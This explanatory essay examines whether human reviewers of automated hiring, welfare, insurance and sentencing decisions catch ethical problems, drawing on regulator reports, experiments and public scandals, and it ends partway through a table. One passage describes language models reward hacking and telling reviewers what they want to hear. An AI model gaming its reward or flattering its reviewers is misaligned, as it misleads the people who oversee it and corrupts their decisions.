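# Does a human reviewer keep an automated workflow ethical? What reviewers must be trained to recognise, challenge and escalate

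## What a human review step is assumed to guarantee

In human-in-the-loop review, a person checks or approves an automated output before it takes effect. Organisations use it where software helps to decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a welfare payment or a diagnosis, and more recently where AI agents write code or act on their own. People usually assume that the reviewer will bring ethical judgement to the work, and care about its quality, in a way that software does not.

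Hiring shows this belief in practice. *Key findings*, part of a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. Everyone who meets the basic requirements takes an online assessment of personality traits the company considers desirable. Tools of this kind commonly turn each applicant's answers into a "fit" score, which a hiring manager reviews on a dashboard before choosing who goes through. Employers generally told the ICO that the software only supported a human decision, because a manager reviewed the scores and made the choice.

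The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study of a manager whose tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager was trained for this situation and told to review every score, but in practice reads the green files, reads some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those red rejections as solely automated decisions, although a human clicked the button. Its test is whether a person can exercise real influence over the decision before it applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. It is uncertain how far this generalises. *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO's summary of the same work, draws on more than 30 employers who volunteered to talk between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO did not audit them or look at what happened to their applicants, so the evidence is about how employers run the review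 step and does not include a count of people wronged.

Employers hope that manager will provide more than a second check. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list three common hopes: that people are better than software at bringing in ethical considerations and social norms, that they are better at judging unusual cases, and that a person and a system together will decide better than either would alone. Critics doubt that anyone can yet make such a partnership work reliably, and experiments on human oversight have given mixed results. Belief in it is still widespread. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that the organisations using a system and the people it affects may both assume that an operator will catch whatever goes wrong.

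### What a reviewer can do, and about what

The hiring manager here is the reviewer, the person assigned to check, approve, change or reject the outputs of an automated workflow. If the manager opens a red file, finds a good candidate and moves that candidate to the next round, that is an override, a decision to change or reject an automated output. If the manager also tells the employer that the assessment wrongly marks down people who have been out of work through illness, that is a challenge, an explicit objection to an output, a rule or the workflow itself. The manager probably has no authority to rewrite the assessment, so the problem needs escalation, which means passing it to someone who has the authority to fix what the reviewer cannot. A manager who only overrides can correct the same fault forty times without anyone learning that the assessment causes it.

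An ethical problem is a feature of an output, rule or process that wrongs someone, whether or not the output is technically accurate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) similarly distinguishes the risks of inaccurate outputs from ethical concerns such as unfair outputs. In an invented case, an employer uses a score to predict which applicants will still be in the job after two years. An applicant with a chronic illness gets a low score, and the prediction may well be right, since people with that illness do leave more often, partly because their employers make no allowance for it. A reviewer who compares the score with the file will find no mistake, but rejecting the applicant because of that score still wrongs them.

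Whether an output is accurate and whether it wrongs anyone are separate questions, and a dashboard of scores helps mainly with the first. The two can overlap. If a poor microphone garbles an applicant's answers and the score drops, the output is inaccurate, and if this happens more often to people with a foreign accent, it is also unfair. Cases where nothing has malfunctioned are harder. The EDPS gives the examples of excessive insurance or loan costs, and of pay that favours a company's profits at its workers' expense. In such cases the reviewer may simply approve the output, because the system and the reviewer both serve the company's goals.

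Organisations also tend to expect a human reviewer to bring a quality culture. The term comes from quality management, the field of standards such as ISO 9001:2026, and means the shared values, attitudes and habits that determine how people treat quality when no rule or inspector compels them. Because these are shared, a new reviewer joins whatever culture the workplace already has. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

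How much a reviewer can change also depends on where the workflow stops to ask. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, make this exact with a device from the theory of computation, the oracle machine: a program that at certain points hands a question to an outside source and carries on with whatever answer comes back. Here the outside source is the human. They count a question as real only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs, and they leave the option of an emergency stop out of the count. That gives three set-ups:

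- **Trivial monitoring** has no real questions. The person can let the process run or halt it, and that is all.
- **Endpoint action** has exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output.
- **Involved interaction** has more than one, potentially without limit, as person and machine pass the work back and forth.

Their example is a route planner, which can offer a driver one route to accept or refuse, offer several to choose from, or plan the trip with the driver, starting with when and where to travel. A company could use the same human icon on its flowchart for all three. A recruiter who can only approve or stop a finished shortlist is in the same position as the driver who is offered one route.

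Even when reviewers are asked a real question, they may not be able to answer it well. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes hypothetical software that reads students' requests for support, sorts and prioritises them, drafts replies and suggests which service should take each case. A member of staff sees a summary and can formally approve, edit or refer, but may not see why the software chose the category or what it left out. The software has already framed the case before the reviewer starts, and with dozens of others waiting, approving it is the quickest way through the queue.

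### Oversight as a job that someone has to assign

If so much depends on the set-up, a definition of oversight should mention more than a person. The definition in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) came out of a 2025 seminar for researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. It describes human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. The definition counts oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

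Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate. "Human oversight does not arise incidentally," they write. An organisation has to designate particular people, train them for the role and give them a place in its structure. A hiring manager who just happens to sit between the score and the rejection letter is therefore not yet overseeing anything. They add that merely having oversight staff does not guarantee a reduction in risk. It may create an illusion of control, and when something fails, the individual overseer can be made a scapegoat for the designers or the organisation.

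The group also splits oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at the system's behaviour over many cases and leads to redesign or retraining. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The group illustrates these layers with another hiring example, in which an AI tool trained on data from 1,000 earlier applicants transcribes recorded interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score.

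The hiring manager provides real-time oversight. A warning tool shows the manager the audio quality and the rate of wrongly transcribed words, and the manager can ignore the score and assess that applicant independently. A technician provides systemic oversight by watching a dashboard for shifts in scores between groups of applicants, and can stop the scoring module. Compliance officers decide whether what the manager and technician report is a fairness issue. They propose fixes and can also stop the module.

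This division of labour undermines much of what employers expect from a single reviewer. An attentive and decent manager who reads one file at a time may never see a gap between groups, because it exists only in the aggregate. Adding layers of review also has a drawback. When Gaube and colleagues documented the hiring case in detail, they found that two formally designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

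### The assumption as a chain

Written out as an argument, the belief that a review step keeps a workflow ethical has four premises:

1. When an output, rule or process wrongs someone, the reviewer notices that it raises an ethical question.
2. Having noticed, the reviewer judges the question correctly.
3. Having judged, the reviewer objects, by an override, a challenge or an escalation.
4. The organisation acts on the objection, so that someone corrects the problem.

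The conclusion depends on all four. Sterz and colleagues reach a similar structure from the philosophy of moral responsibility. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation and of what would help), self-control, and fitting intentions (actually wanting to reduce the risk). Epistemic access covers noticing and much of judging, while objecting requires self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power makes the objection count, and Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options", where the person only seems able to influence the result.

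Both of the later premises have proved false in publicly known cases. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this for fear of scrutiny from above. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 percent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. In either case, an adviser or expert could have noticed the problem and judged it correctly without changing the result.

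The first three premises are close to a well-known account of moral behaviour. The psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components: sensitivity (seeing that a situation raises a moral issue and whom it affects), judgement (working out which action is right), motivation (putting that action above competing concerns) and implementation (having the persistence and skill to carry it through). The noticing premise corresponds to sensitivity and the judging premise to judgement. Objecting requires both motivation and implementation, since a reviewer may want to object but fail to do so. The fourth premise, that the employer acts on what a reviewer reports, has no counterpart in Rest's model because the model describes an individual.

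Evidence from dentistry gives some support to Rest's view that the components are distinct. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) used records from 385 dental students on an ethics curriculum that measured all four. The correlations between the measures ran from −0.08 to 0.34. Even at the highest correlation, one score accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in another, so students who reasoned well about ethics did not reliably spot ethical issues unprompted. The result probably overstates the separation somewhat. Scores in professional schools tend to bunch together, which lowers correlations, and the sensitivity test was noisy enough that the researchers had to rescore a random sample of 120 portfolios. Still, an employer who hires people for good judgement has little reason to assume that they will also notice ethical issues.

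*Putting the Pieces Back Together* treats moral behaviour as the product of these distinct components interacting. It adds that features of the issue itself, its "moral intensity", affect the whole process. A glaring injustice, for example, is easier to notice, judge and object to.

Because each premise depends on the one before, the losses multiply. The following figures are invented and serve only to show the structure. Say that a reviewer notices 60 percent of the ethical problems in the queue, judges 80 percent of those correctly and objects to half of the ones so judged, and that the organisation then corrects 70 percent of what the reviewer objects to. The share corrected is

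$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.168$$

or about one problem in six, although no single figure is below one half. Two possible improvements compare as follows.

| Invented scenario | Notices | Judges correctly | Objects | Organisation acts | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| Better noticing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| More objecting | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.30 |

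Raising a link to 0.9 helps most when that link is the weakest, which in this example is objecting. Even a flawless reviewer, with 1.0 in each of the first three columns, would get only 70 percent of problems corrected, because the last figure depends on the organisation.

These are conditional probabilities. The 0.5 is the chance that the reviewer objects given that they have noticed the problem and judged it correctly, and the 0.7 applies only to problems the reviewer has objected to. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied without assuming that the links are independent, but changing one link can change the next. Training that raises noticing from 0.6 to 0.9 will presumably lead reviewers to notice subtler problems, which are harder to judge. If correct judgement fell to 0.7 as a result, the share corrected would be 0.22 instead of 0.25. The product also leaves out objections to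 sound outputs and corrections that come by another route, such as an applicant's appeal.

The same arithmetic applies to the manager with the red, amber and green files. A reviewer has to open a file before noticing anything wrong with it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the manager properly reads one red file in ten and notices 60 percent of the problems in those. The first link, noticing, is then 0.06, and the share of problems corrected in red files is 0.0168, or roughly one in sixty. For the green files, which the manager reads in full, it is still one in six.

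## Whether a human's presence prevents unethical decisions

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants. Some of them received advice from an AI tool that discriminated by gender and nationality. The researchers told these participants that the tool discriminated and that they could ignore its advice, but they followed it as often as other participants followed a fair tool's advice. The experiment therefore tests what people do once they know about discrimination, rather than whether they notice it.

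### Professionals who knew the tool discriminated

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to serve as applicants whose real performance they could measure. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for a job. They also played a lending game in which each received 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers trained two kinds of prediction model on these results. The "fair" kind used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" kind also used gender and nationality, and its predictions strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans.

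Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 chose without a tool, 474 had the fair tool and 477 had the generic one. The tool graded each of an applicant's characteristics from double minus to double plus and gave an overall grade. Participants in the generic group read that relying on the tool might lead them to discriminate, and one of the comprehension questions was about this. The questions were demanding, and 985 of the 2,852 people who entered the study failed them.

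Without a tool, the professionals had small biases of their own. A woman paired with an otherwise similar man had about a 54 percent chance of being chosen. An applicant from the other country was 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen, roughly the effect of one step on the interview scale (3.2 points). Together, the recorded characteristics explained only about 3 percent of the variation in choices, and the chosen applicants performed no better than a random draw would have.

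The tools had little influence on participants' decisions. Even when a tool graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants agreed with it only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The headline finding is that people followed the discriminatory tool as often as the fair one, but they hardly followed either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice. They contrast it with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it omits, without enough independent checking.

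Participants rejected the generic tool's advice as often as the fair tool's, and afterwards they rated the two tools as equally fair, although they had read what each one did. If they had been objecting to discrimination in particular, they would have rejected the generic tool's advice more often. An override rate near one half would look like vigorous oversight on a manager's dashboard, but here the overrides had no visible connection with discrimination.

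The generic tool still moved choices against Italian applicants, most of all among Italian participants, who had shown no such bias when choosing alone. The effect on gender is less clear, so the nationality result is safer to rely on. With the fair tool, the small preference for women disappeared. For the generic tool, the summary by Gaudeul and colleagues reports a bias against women, but their detailed analysis finds that bias among male participants and describes gender discrimination as reduced overall.

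The preferences participants stated before the task affected their choices about equally with the fair tool, the generic tool and no tool. Sixty percent had said they preferred German applicants, 51 percent had said they preferred men, and only 17 percent had called gender irrelevant. German participants still showed bias against Italians when they used the fair tool, even though it ignored nationality.

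Participants earned more when the people they chose performed well, and the generic model predicted performance better than the fair model, with 91.7 percent accuracy against 84.5 percent in the lending task. The true accuracies may be lower because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test the models on. Even so, the pay scheme rewarded participants for accepting a more accurate output that wronged someone. A lender could easily create the same incentive with a bonus for repaid loans.

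The researchers also interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. Several said they would put their employer's instructions ahead of their own doubts, even when they could see that a recommendation favoured certain groups. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said one German banker. Most did not know whether their company had any organised way to prevent discrimination by AI systems, and participants asked for guidance on when to override recommendations. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest that the warning made so little difference because some of these professionals understood the problem and did not think objecting was their job.

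The experiment had no group in which the generic tool decided alone. Since that tool gave gender a high weight, it would presumably have picked the man in most mixed pairs, and reviewers who agreed with it 55 percent of the time must have produced a much weaker bias towards men. They reduced the bias by more or less ignoring the tool, which also weakened the effect of the fair tool's advice. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers failed to single out discrimination, but not that the outcomes were as bad as they would have been without a reviewer.

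### People who had to notice the bias themselves

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an American experiment in which 528 people recruited online screened résumés for 16 occupations, half high-status (nurse practitioner, construction manager) and half low-status (housekeeper, usher). The researchers did not warn participants about the AI recommendations, and said only that they wanted to know whether these resembled human ones and saved time.

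Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates had similar qualifications. Two were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Names and student societies signalled race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers dropped any trial in which a participant chose that person. Every remaining selection therefore had two candidates from one group and one from the other, and the researchers measured how often the majority was White.

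The researchers used a simulated AI to make the recommendations so that they could set its bias. For the moderate settings, they matched the size of the bias that three real language models showed when ranking résumés. They also reversed the direction of the bias to see whether people resist one kind more than another. In the severe settings, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

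| Simulated AI's recommendations | AI favoured White candidates | People favoured White candidates, high-status jobs | People favoured White candidates, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74–77% | 75% | 70% |
| Severely pro-White | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately pro-non-White | 24–26% | 25% | 23% |
| Severely pro-non-White | 0% | 9% | 14% |

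People choosing alone or with balanced advice showed no significant racial preference. When the AI's advice was biased, their choices shifted in the same direction and by almost exactly the same amount. A few comparisons involving moderate bias were not statistically significant, but the results for severe bias were clear.

Thinking poorly of the AI's recommendations only partly protected participants from their influence. Among participants who called the recommendations poor, severely biased advice in favour of non-White candidates for high-status jobs still lowered the chance of a White majority by 44.6 percentage points. This exploratory analysis found no detectable difference by hiring experience or familiarity with AI in hiring.

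The study's design probably increased reliance on the AI. The four serious candidates were about equally good, so the AI's recommendation was often the only difference between them, and participants could follow it without choosing a clearly weaker candidate. A recruiter with a clear favourite would presumably rely on it less. The injustice was also hard to notice because it showed only in the aggregate. It is not unusual for two recommended candidates to both be White, and each participant saw only three sets of recommendations, one of them balanced.

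Agreement was 55 percent in the European study and 90 percent here, but the studies' designs do not support attributing the difference to the professionals' expertise or to the warning. The studies measured different things, and the European participants had also written down their own preferences before they saw any advice. Wilson and colleagues note that earlier findings also conflict on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias.

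Both experiments were short, whereas a working reviewer may use the same tool for years. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that tools that give direct answers led to more reliance over time, and that people who had come to rely on them missed even obvious errors. If that holds at work, a one-off experiment may overstate how well reviewers perform.

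### Review steps at a tax office and an insurer

Officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had less to go on than the participants in these experiments, who could at least read what they were judging. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being incorrect or fraudulent. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), describes how the highest-scoring applications went to an official for manual review. The official received no information about why the model had scored a family highly. Not having Dutch citizenship was one factor that raised the score.

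An official in that position can check a family's paperwork but not why the family was flagged. If the score is high because the mother holds a foreign passport, the official can't see that in the file and examines her receipts more closely than her neighbour's. The closer examination will turn up more mistakes, which then seem to confirm the score.

Better information would not have prevented all the harm. The Dutch parliament's inquiry report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), condemned the practice of making parents repay a whole year's benefit if they could not account for a small part of their costs. Officials who applied that rule correctly still ruined people. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

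Cigna, an American health insurer, had qualified reviewers with the authority to decide claims. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's PxDx system compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company accepted for it. When the two did not match, company doctors signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

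Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures. It also said that the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it. However, a patient whose claim is denied after treatment may still have to pay the bill. The doctors could not have weighed each patient's circumstances, because nobody can open a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The timing does not show how many denials were wrong, since a mismatch between two codes may often be a good reason to refuse a claim.

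### What 41 policies take for granted

Governments have required human review by law on the assumption that it is effective. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts on how people should oversee public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that a human keeps the discretion to disagree with the algorithm. Seven go further and ask for "meaningful" human involvement, but none of those seven defines it precisely.

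His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. Having someone click "approve" can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. When people have real discretion, they tend to use it in the wrong places. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overruled risk scores to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Even "meaningful" oversight relies on remedies such as explanations of the algorithm's output, which in some studies made people trust wrong recommendations more.

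The second objection is that if review does not work but everyone believes it does, it makes a bad tool easier to adopt and gives the people who chose it somebody to blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green agrees that the investigators were careless, but holds those who bought and deployed such a system more responsible.

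In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court relied on the same assumption when it allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided that they kept their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that may only support a sentence the judge would have given anyway. To improve sentences, a score has to change some of them, and then the judge's independence is no longer the safeguard the court took it for.

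Most of the evidence Green cites concerns accuracy, or whether people can tell a good prediction from a bad one, though the findings on race and detention come closer to ethics. He also cites research selectively, as a legal argument does. His claim that the "vast majority" of research counts against human reviewers is therefore a considered judgement, not based on a count of every study on each side.

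### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

The best-known evidence in favour of human review comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones the county's hotline to report that a child may be at risk, a screener decides whether to send an investigator. To inform that decision, a tool scores how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong inputs, so screeners sometimes saw a miscalculated score.

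De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault as a natural experiment, comparing screeners' decisions when the displayed score was right with their decisions when it was wrong. Screeners had not been told about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green mentions this result as an exception to most of the evidence.

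The most likely explanation is that the screeners had information besides the score. They knew what the caller had alleged and could look up the family's history, so they could notice when a score did not fit. A Dutch official who saw a risk flag without reasons had no comparable way to test it. The two workplaces differ in many other ways, so the comparison suggests, but does not prove, that independent information matters.

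The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have calculated from correct inputs. If the model treats poor families unfairly because they appear more often in public records, a correctly calculated score carries that unfairness, but the study does not count it as an error. The screeners showed that people can catch a malfunction. The European experiment instead tested whether people would catch a tool that works as designed and still wrongs people.

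The newer experiments are also somewhat encouraging. In Wilson and colleagues' severe settings, people's choices were 9 to 15 points less biased than the AI's recommendations. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them shifted by only about 4 points on average when severely biased advice followed the familiar stereotype of White candidates for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones, but by 49 points when it ran against that stereotype. Perhaps they recognised the familiar injustice and discounted the advice. A reviewer who did the same would be some use against well-known prejudices, but much less against an odd pattern that a model had picked up by itself.

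### When a reviewer adds errors

A reviewer can miss a problem or bring an existing prejudice to the decision. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment*, an article in the journal *Ethics & Human Research*, argues that a reviewer's involvement also creates new ways to fail on committees that vet research on human subjects. Suppose a language model sorts study plans by how much ethical scrutiny they need. It cannot observe whether participants will really be free to refuse, so it has to use a proxy, an observable stand-in such as the wording of the consent form. The committee's reviewer is there to make up for the difference between the proxy and the ethical principle it stands for.

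It names four problems: hallucination (the model makes something up), over-reliance on the model, reward hacking (the model learns to score well without doing the task well) and sycophancy (the model tells people what they want to hear). It attributes all four to the way human feedback interacts with what the model has been trained to maximise. For example, a reviewer who tends to approve plans with little scrutiny when the consent forms are tidy could teach the model to prioritise tidiness.

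The argument is conceptual, and it fits some set-ups better than others. Reward hacking and sycophancy require a model that learns from the reviewer or responds to them in conversation, so neither can arise when the model is fixed and the reviewer only clicks "approve" or "reject". Over-reliance usually leaves an existing error in place, which makes the reviewer useless but does not make the decision worse. The mechanism is therefore plausible for a chatbot that a committee member argues with, or for a model that the committee keeps retraining, but weak for a simple sorting tool.

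The broader conclusion does not depend on that mechanism. In the European experiment the models never learned from the participants, and people still brought a preference about nationality to decisions where the fair tool had none. Whether a reviewer does harm on balance is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of outputs the system gets wrong, *r* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *a* the share of sound outputs that the reviewer spoils. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

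$$e(1-r) + (1-e)a$$

and review reduces errors only if

$$\frac{r}{a} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

Suppose a committee uses a model to assess 1,000 study plans, and a human reviewer corrects half of the model's errors but wrongly reverses 4 percent of its sound decisions. If the model gets 200 plans wrong, the reviewer fixes 100 and adds 32 new errors among the other 800, leaving 132 errors instead of 200. If a better model gets only 50 wrong, the same reviewer fixes 25 but adds 38, leaving 63 errors instead of 50.

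So a reviewer can improve a poor system's decisions but, with the same skill, worsen a good one's. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but in ethics they seldom are. If approving a dangerous trial is far worse than sending a harmless survey to the full committee, a reviewer who catches the dangerous trials may be worth having despite many needless referrals. An organisation that wants to know whether review helps in its own workflow needs estimates of all three quantities, and it can't get any of them from the number of overrides.

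### Moving the burden to institutions

Green would make government agencies responsible for showing that human review works, rather than drop it and let the algorithms run alone. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate at all, and produce evidence that its planned human oversight is effective and that the tool improves people's decisions. It would then publish this justification, and could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved it through a democratic process. If an agency trusts a tool so little that it expects frequent overrides, Green says, it should improve the tool or stop using it.

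This puts the question to employers, who can decide whether nationality belongs in a fraud model and how much time each claim in a doctor's batch deserves. The benefits official and the doctor cannot make those decisions themselves.

Approval in advance can miss faults like the one in Allegheny, where the scores went wrong in daily use. An agency that had approved a sound model would still have needed someone to question a strange score when it appeared. Green's scheme allows for such a reviewer, provided the agency can show that the reviewer helps.

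Gaudeul and colleagues raise a harder objection to Green, that if an organisation's unwritten rules are biased, its oversight may be biased too. Their interviewees deferred to company policy, and the Dutch tax authority's repayment practice was itself a policy. Green's proposal therefore depends heavily on its public stage, where people outside the agency can refuse. He offers it as a design for regulation and does not test whether public review would catch what the agency had missed or chosen to ignore.

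## The ethical problems a reviewer must be able to recognise

Reviewers can question only what they can see, and a case file shows some ethical problems but not others. An invented criminal conviction appears in the text of a single summary, while a gap in outcomes between men and women appears only when someone counts a few hundred decisions. If every file follows an unjust rule, no file shows that the rule is unjust. An AI agent can also misbehave while producing a result that looks good. Employers that sort these problems by where the evidence is also learn what to put on the reviewer's screen.

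The same feature can be harmless in one workplace and a serious problem in another. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) gives the example of a surveillance camera, which calls for different measures in a prison, an airport and a school. Its checklist of issues is deliberately incomplete. A telltale sign therefore gives a reviewer reason to look closer, but does not prove that an output wrongs anyone.

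### In a single output

A hiring tool might mark down an applicant for a warehouse job and list "possible family commitments" among its reasons. A reason unrelated to the work is the clearest sign that an irrelevant personal trait has affected the score, but often the tool gives no such reason. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models used in hiring, reports that the model Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 under names associated with Hispanic men and 85 under names associated with South Asian women. A reviewer who sees only the 78 will find it plausible. The difference shows up only if someone changes the name and rescores the résumé several times, since a language model's scores can vary from run to run. Reviewers need a way to run this test, or a colleague who runs it for them.

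Deleting names from résumés helps less than employers might hope. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, took 100 neutral résumés from Singapore and made 4,000 variants that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two genders through languages, hobbies, volunteering and student activities. The models inferred these traits accurately and favoured the markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, while hobbies and activities helped to reveal gender. Because such details can stand in for ethnicity or gender, reviewers should look for credit or blame for anything the job does not require, so they have to know the job. Mandarin, for example, is irrelevant to most accounting posts but essential if the clients speak it.

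Telling the model to be fair does not reliably remove bias either. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, and all five favoured women. An instruction to be gender-neutral made no meaningful difference. A reviewer who finds that instruction in the system's settings can tell what the employer wanted, but still has no evidence of how the model behaves.

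Invented evidence calls for a different check. For example, a tool might condense a 40-page benefits file into a paragraph that says the claimant turned down two job offers, when the file contains only one offer, which the claimant accepted. The sign of invention is a specific claim with no source in the file. Specific details also make a summary convincing, so a reviewer who reads only the summary has little reason to doubt it. A reviewer can't check every sentence of every summary, but can trace the two or three claims that the decision depends on if the tool links each claim to a page.

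A true statement will pass that check even if the organisation should not be using it. For example, a report on a prospective tenant might correctly mention visits to a fertility clinic, inferred from location data that the landlord's supplier bought from a broker. The reviewer should stop at any fact that the applicant did not supply and no document explains. The reviewer then has to ask where it came from and what entitles the landlord to use it. If nobody can answer, the data should not count towards the decision.

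Treatment that would be fine for most people can wrong those who are vulnerable. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, describe a student who keeps doing badly in exams and assignments. A system that applies one fixed standard records the failures. A teacher who talks to the student may learn about an undiagnosed illness or younger siblings who need looking after, and can then extend a deadline or arrange support. Corrêa and colleagues use the case to argue that human oversight can bring empathy into decisions, but it doesn't show that reviewers usually do so. The sign to look for is a standard response to a file that contains something unusual, such as a sentence about a hospital stay in a comments box. Sometimes the decisive fact is not in the file, and the reviewer can learn it only by contacting the person.

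An answer can also fail the person who relies on it even when every sentence is accurate. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline, so a citizen who follows the advice misses the scheme. A reviewer can find such an omission by asking whether a citizen with no other information would succeed by doing exactly what the answer suggests. Comparing the answer with the eligibility rules will not expose the gap, because the answer states those rules correctly.

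### Across many cases

Suppose a hiring tool assesses 200 men and 200 women, and recommends 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The rates are 30 percent and 20 percent, and their ratio is

$$\frac{40/200}{60/200} = \frac{0.20}{0.30} \approx 0.67$$

Under the four-fifths guideline, a long-standing American rule of thumb for hiring, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning that a selection method may be disadvantaging a group. This tool's ratio is well below that, and it would have had to recommend 48 women to reach 0.8.

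A reviewer who sees ten of the men and ten of the women, chosen at random, will find on average three recommended men and two recommended women. Chance can easily hide a difference that small. In about 40 percent of such samples, the reviewer will see at least as many recommended women as recommended men. An even-handed tool that recommended a quarter of each group would produce more recommended men than women in about 40 percent of samples. The reviewer cannot tell which tool is in use, however carefully they read the 20 files.

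Calculating the ratio for the sample does not help. If the tool recommends two of ten women and three of ten men, the ratio is also 0.67, but one more recommended woman would raise it to 1. The evidence from all 400 applicants is much stronger, because an even-handed tool would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more, in either direction, only about 2 percent of the time. With 100 men and 100 women, it would do so about 10 percent of the time, which would justify a closer look but not much confidence.

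A low ratio may mean that the tool is unfairly rewarding something that only seems to matter for the job, or that the applicants differ in some way that does matter. The tool can also be unfair when the ratio is 1. It could score well-qualified women too low and equal numbers of poorly qualified women too high, or treat women well on the whole but older women badly.

Drift is harder to see because no single month looks alarming. In the invented figures below, the tool always recommends 60 of 200 men, but the number of women it recommends falls by four every two months.

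| Month | Women recommended, out of 200 | Ratio to men's rate | Expected among ten women the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 56 | 0.93 | 2.8 |
| March | 52 | 0.87 | 2.6 |
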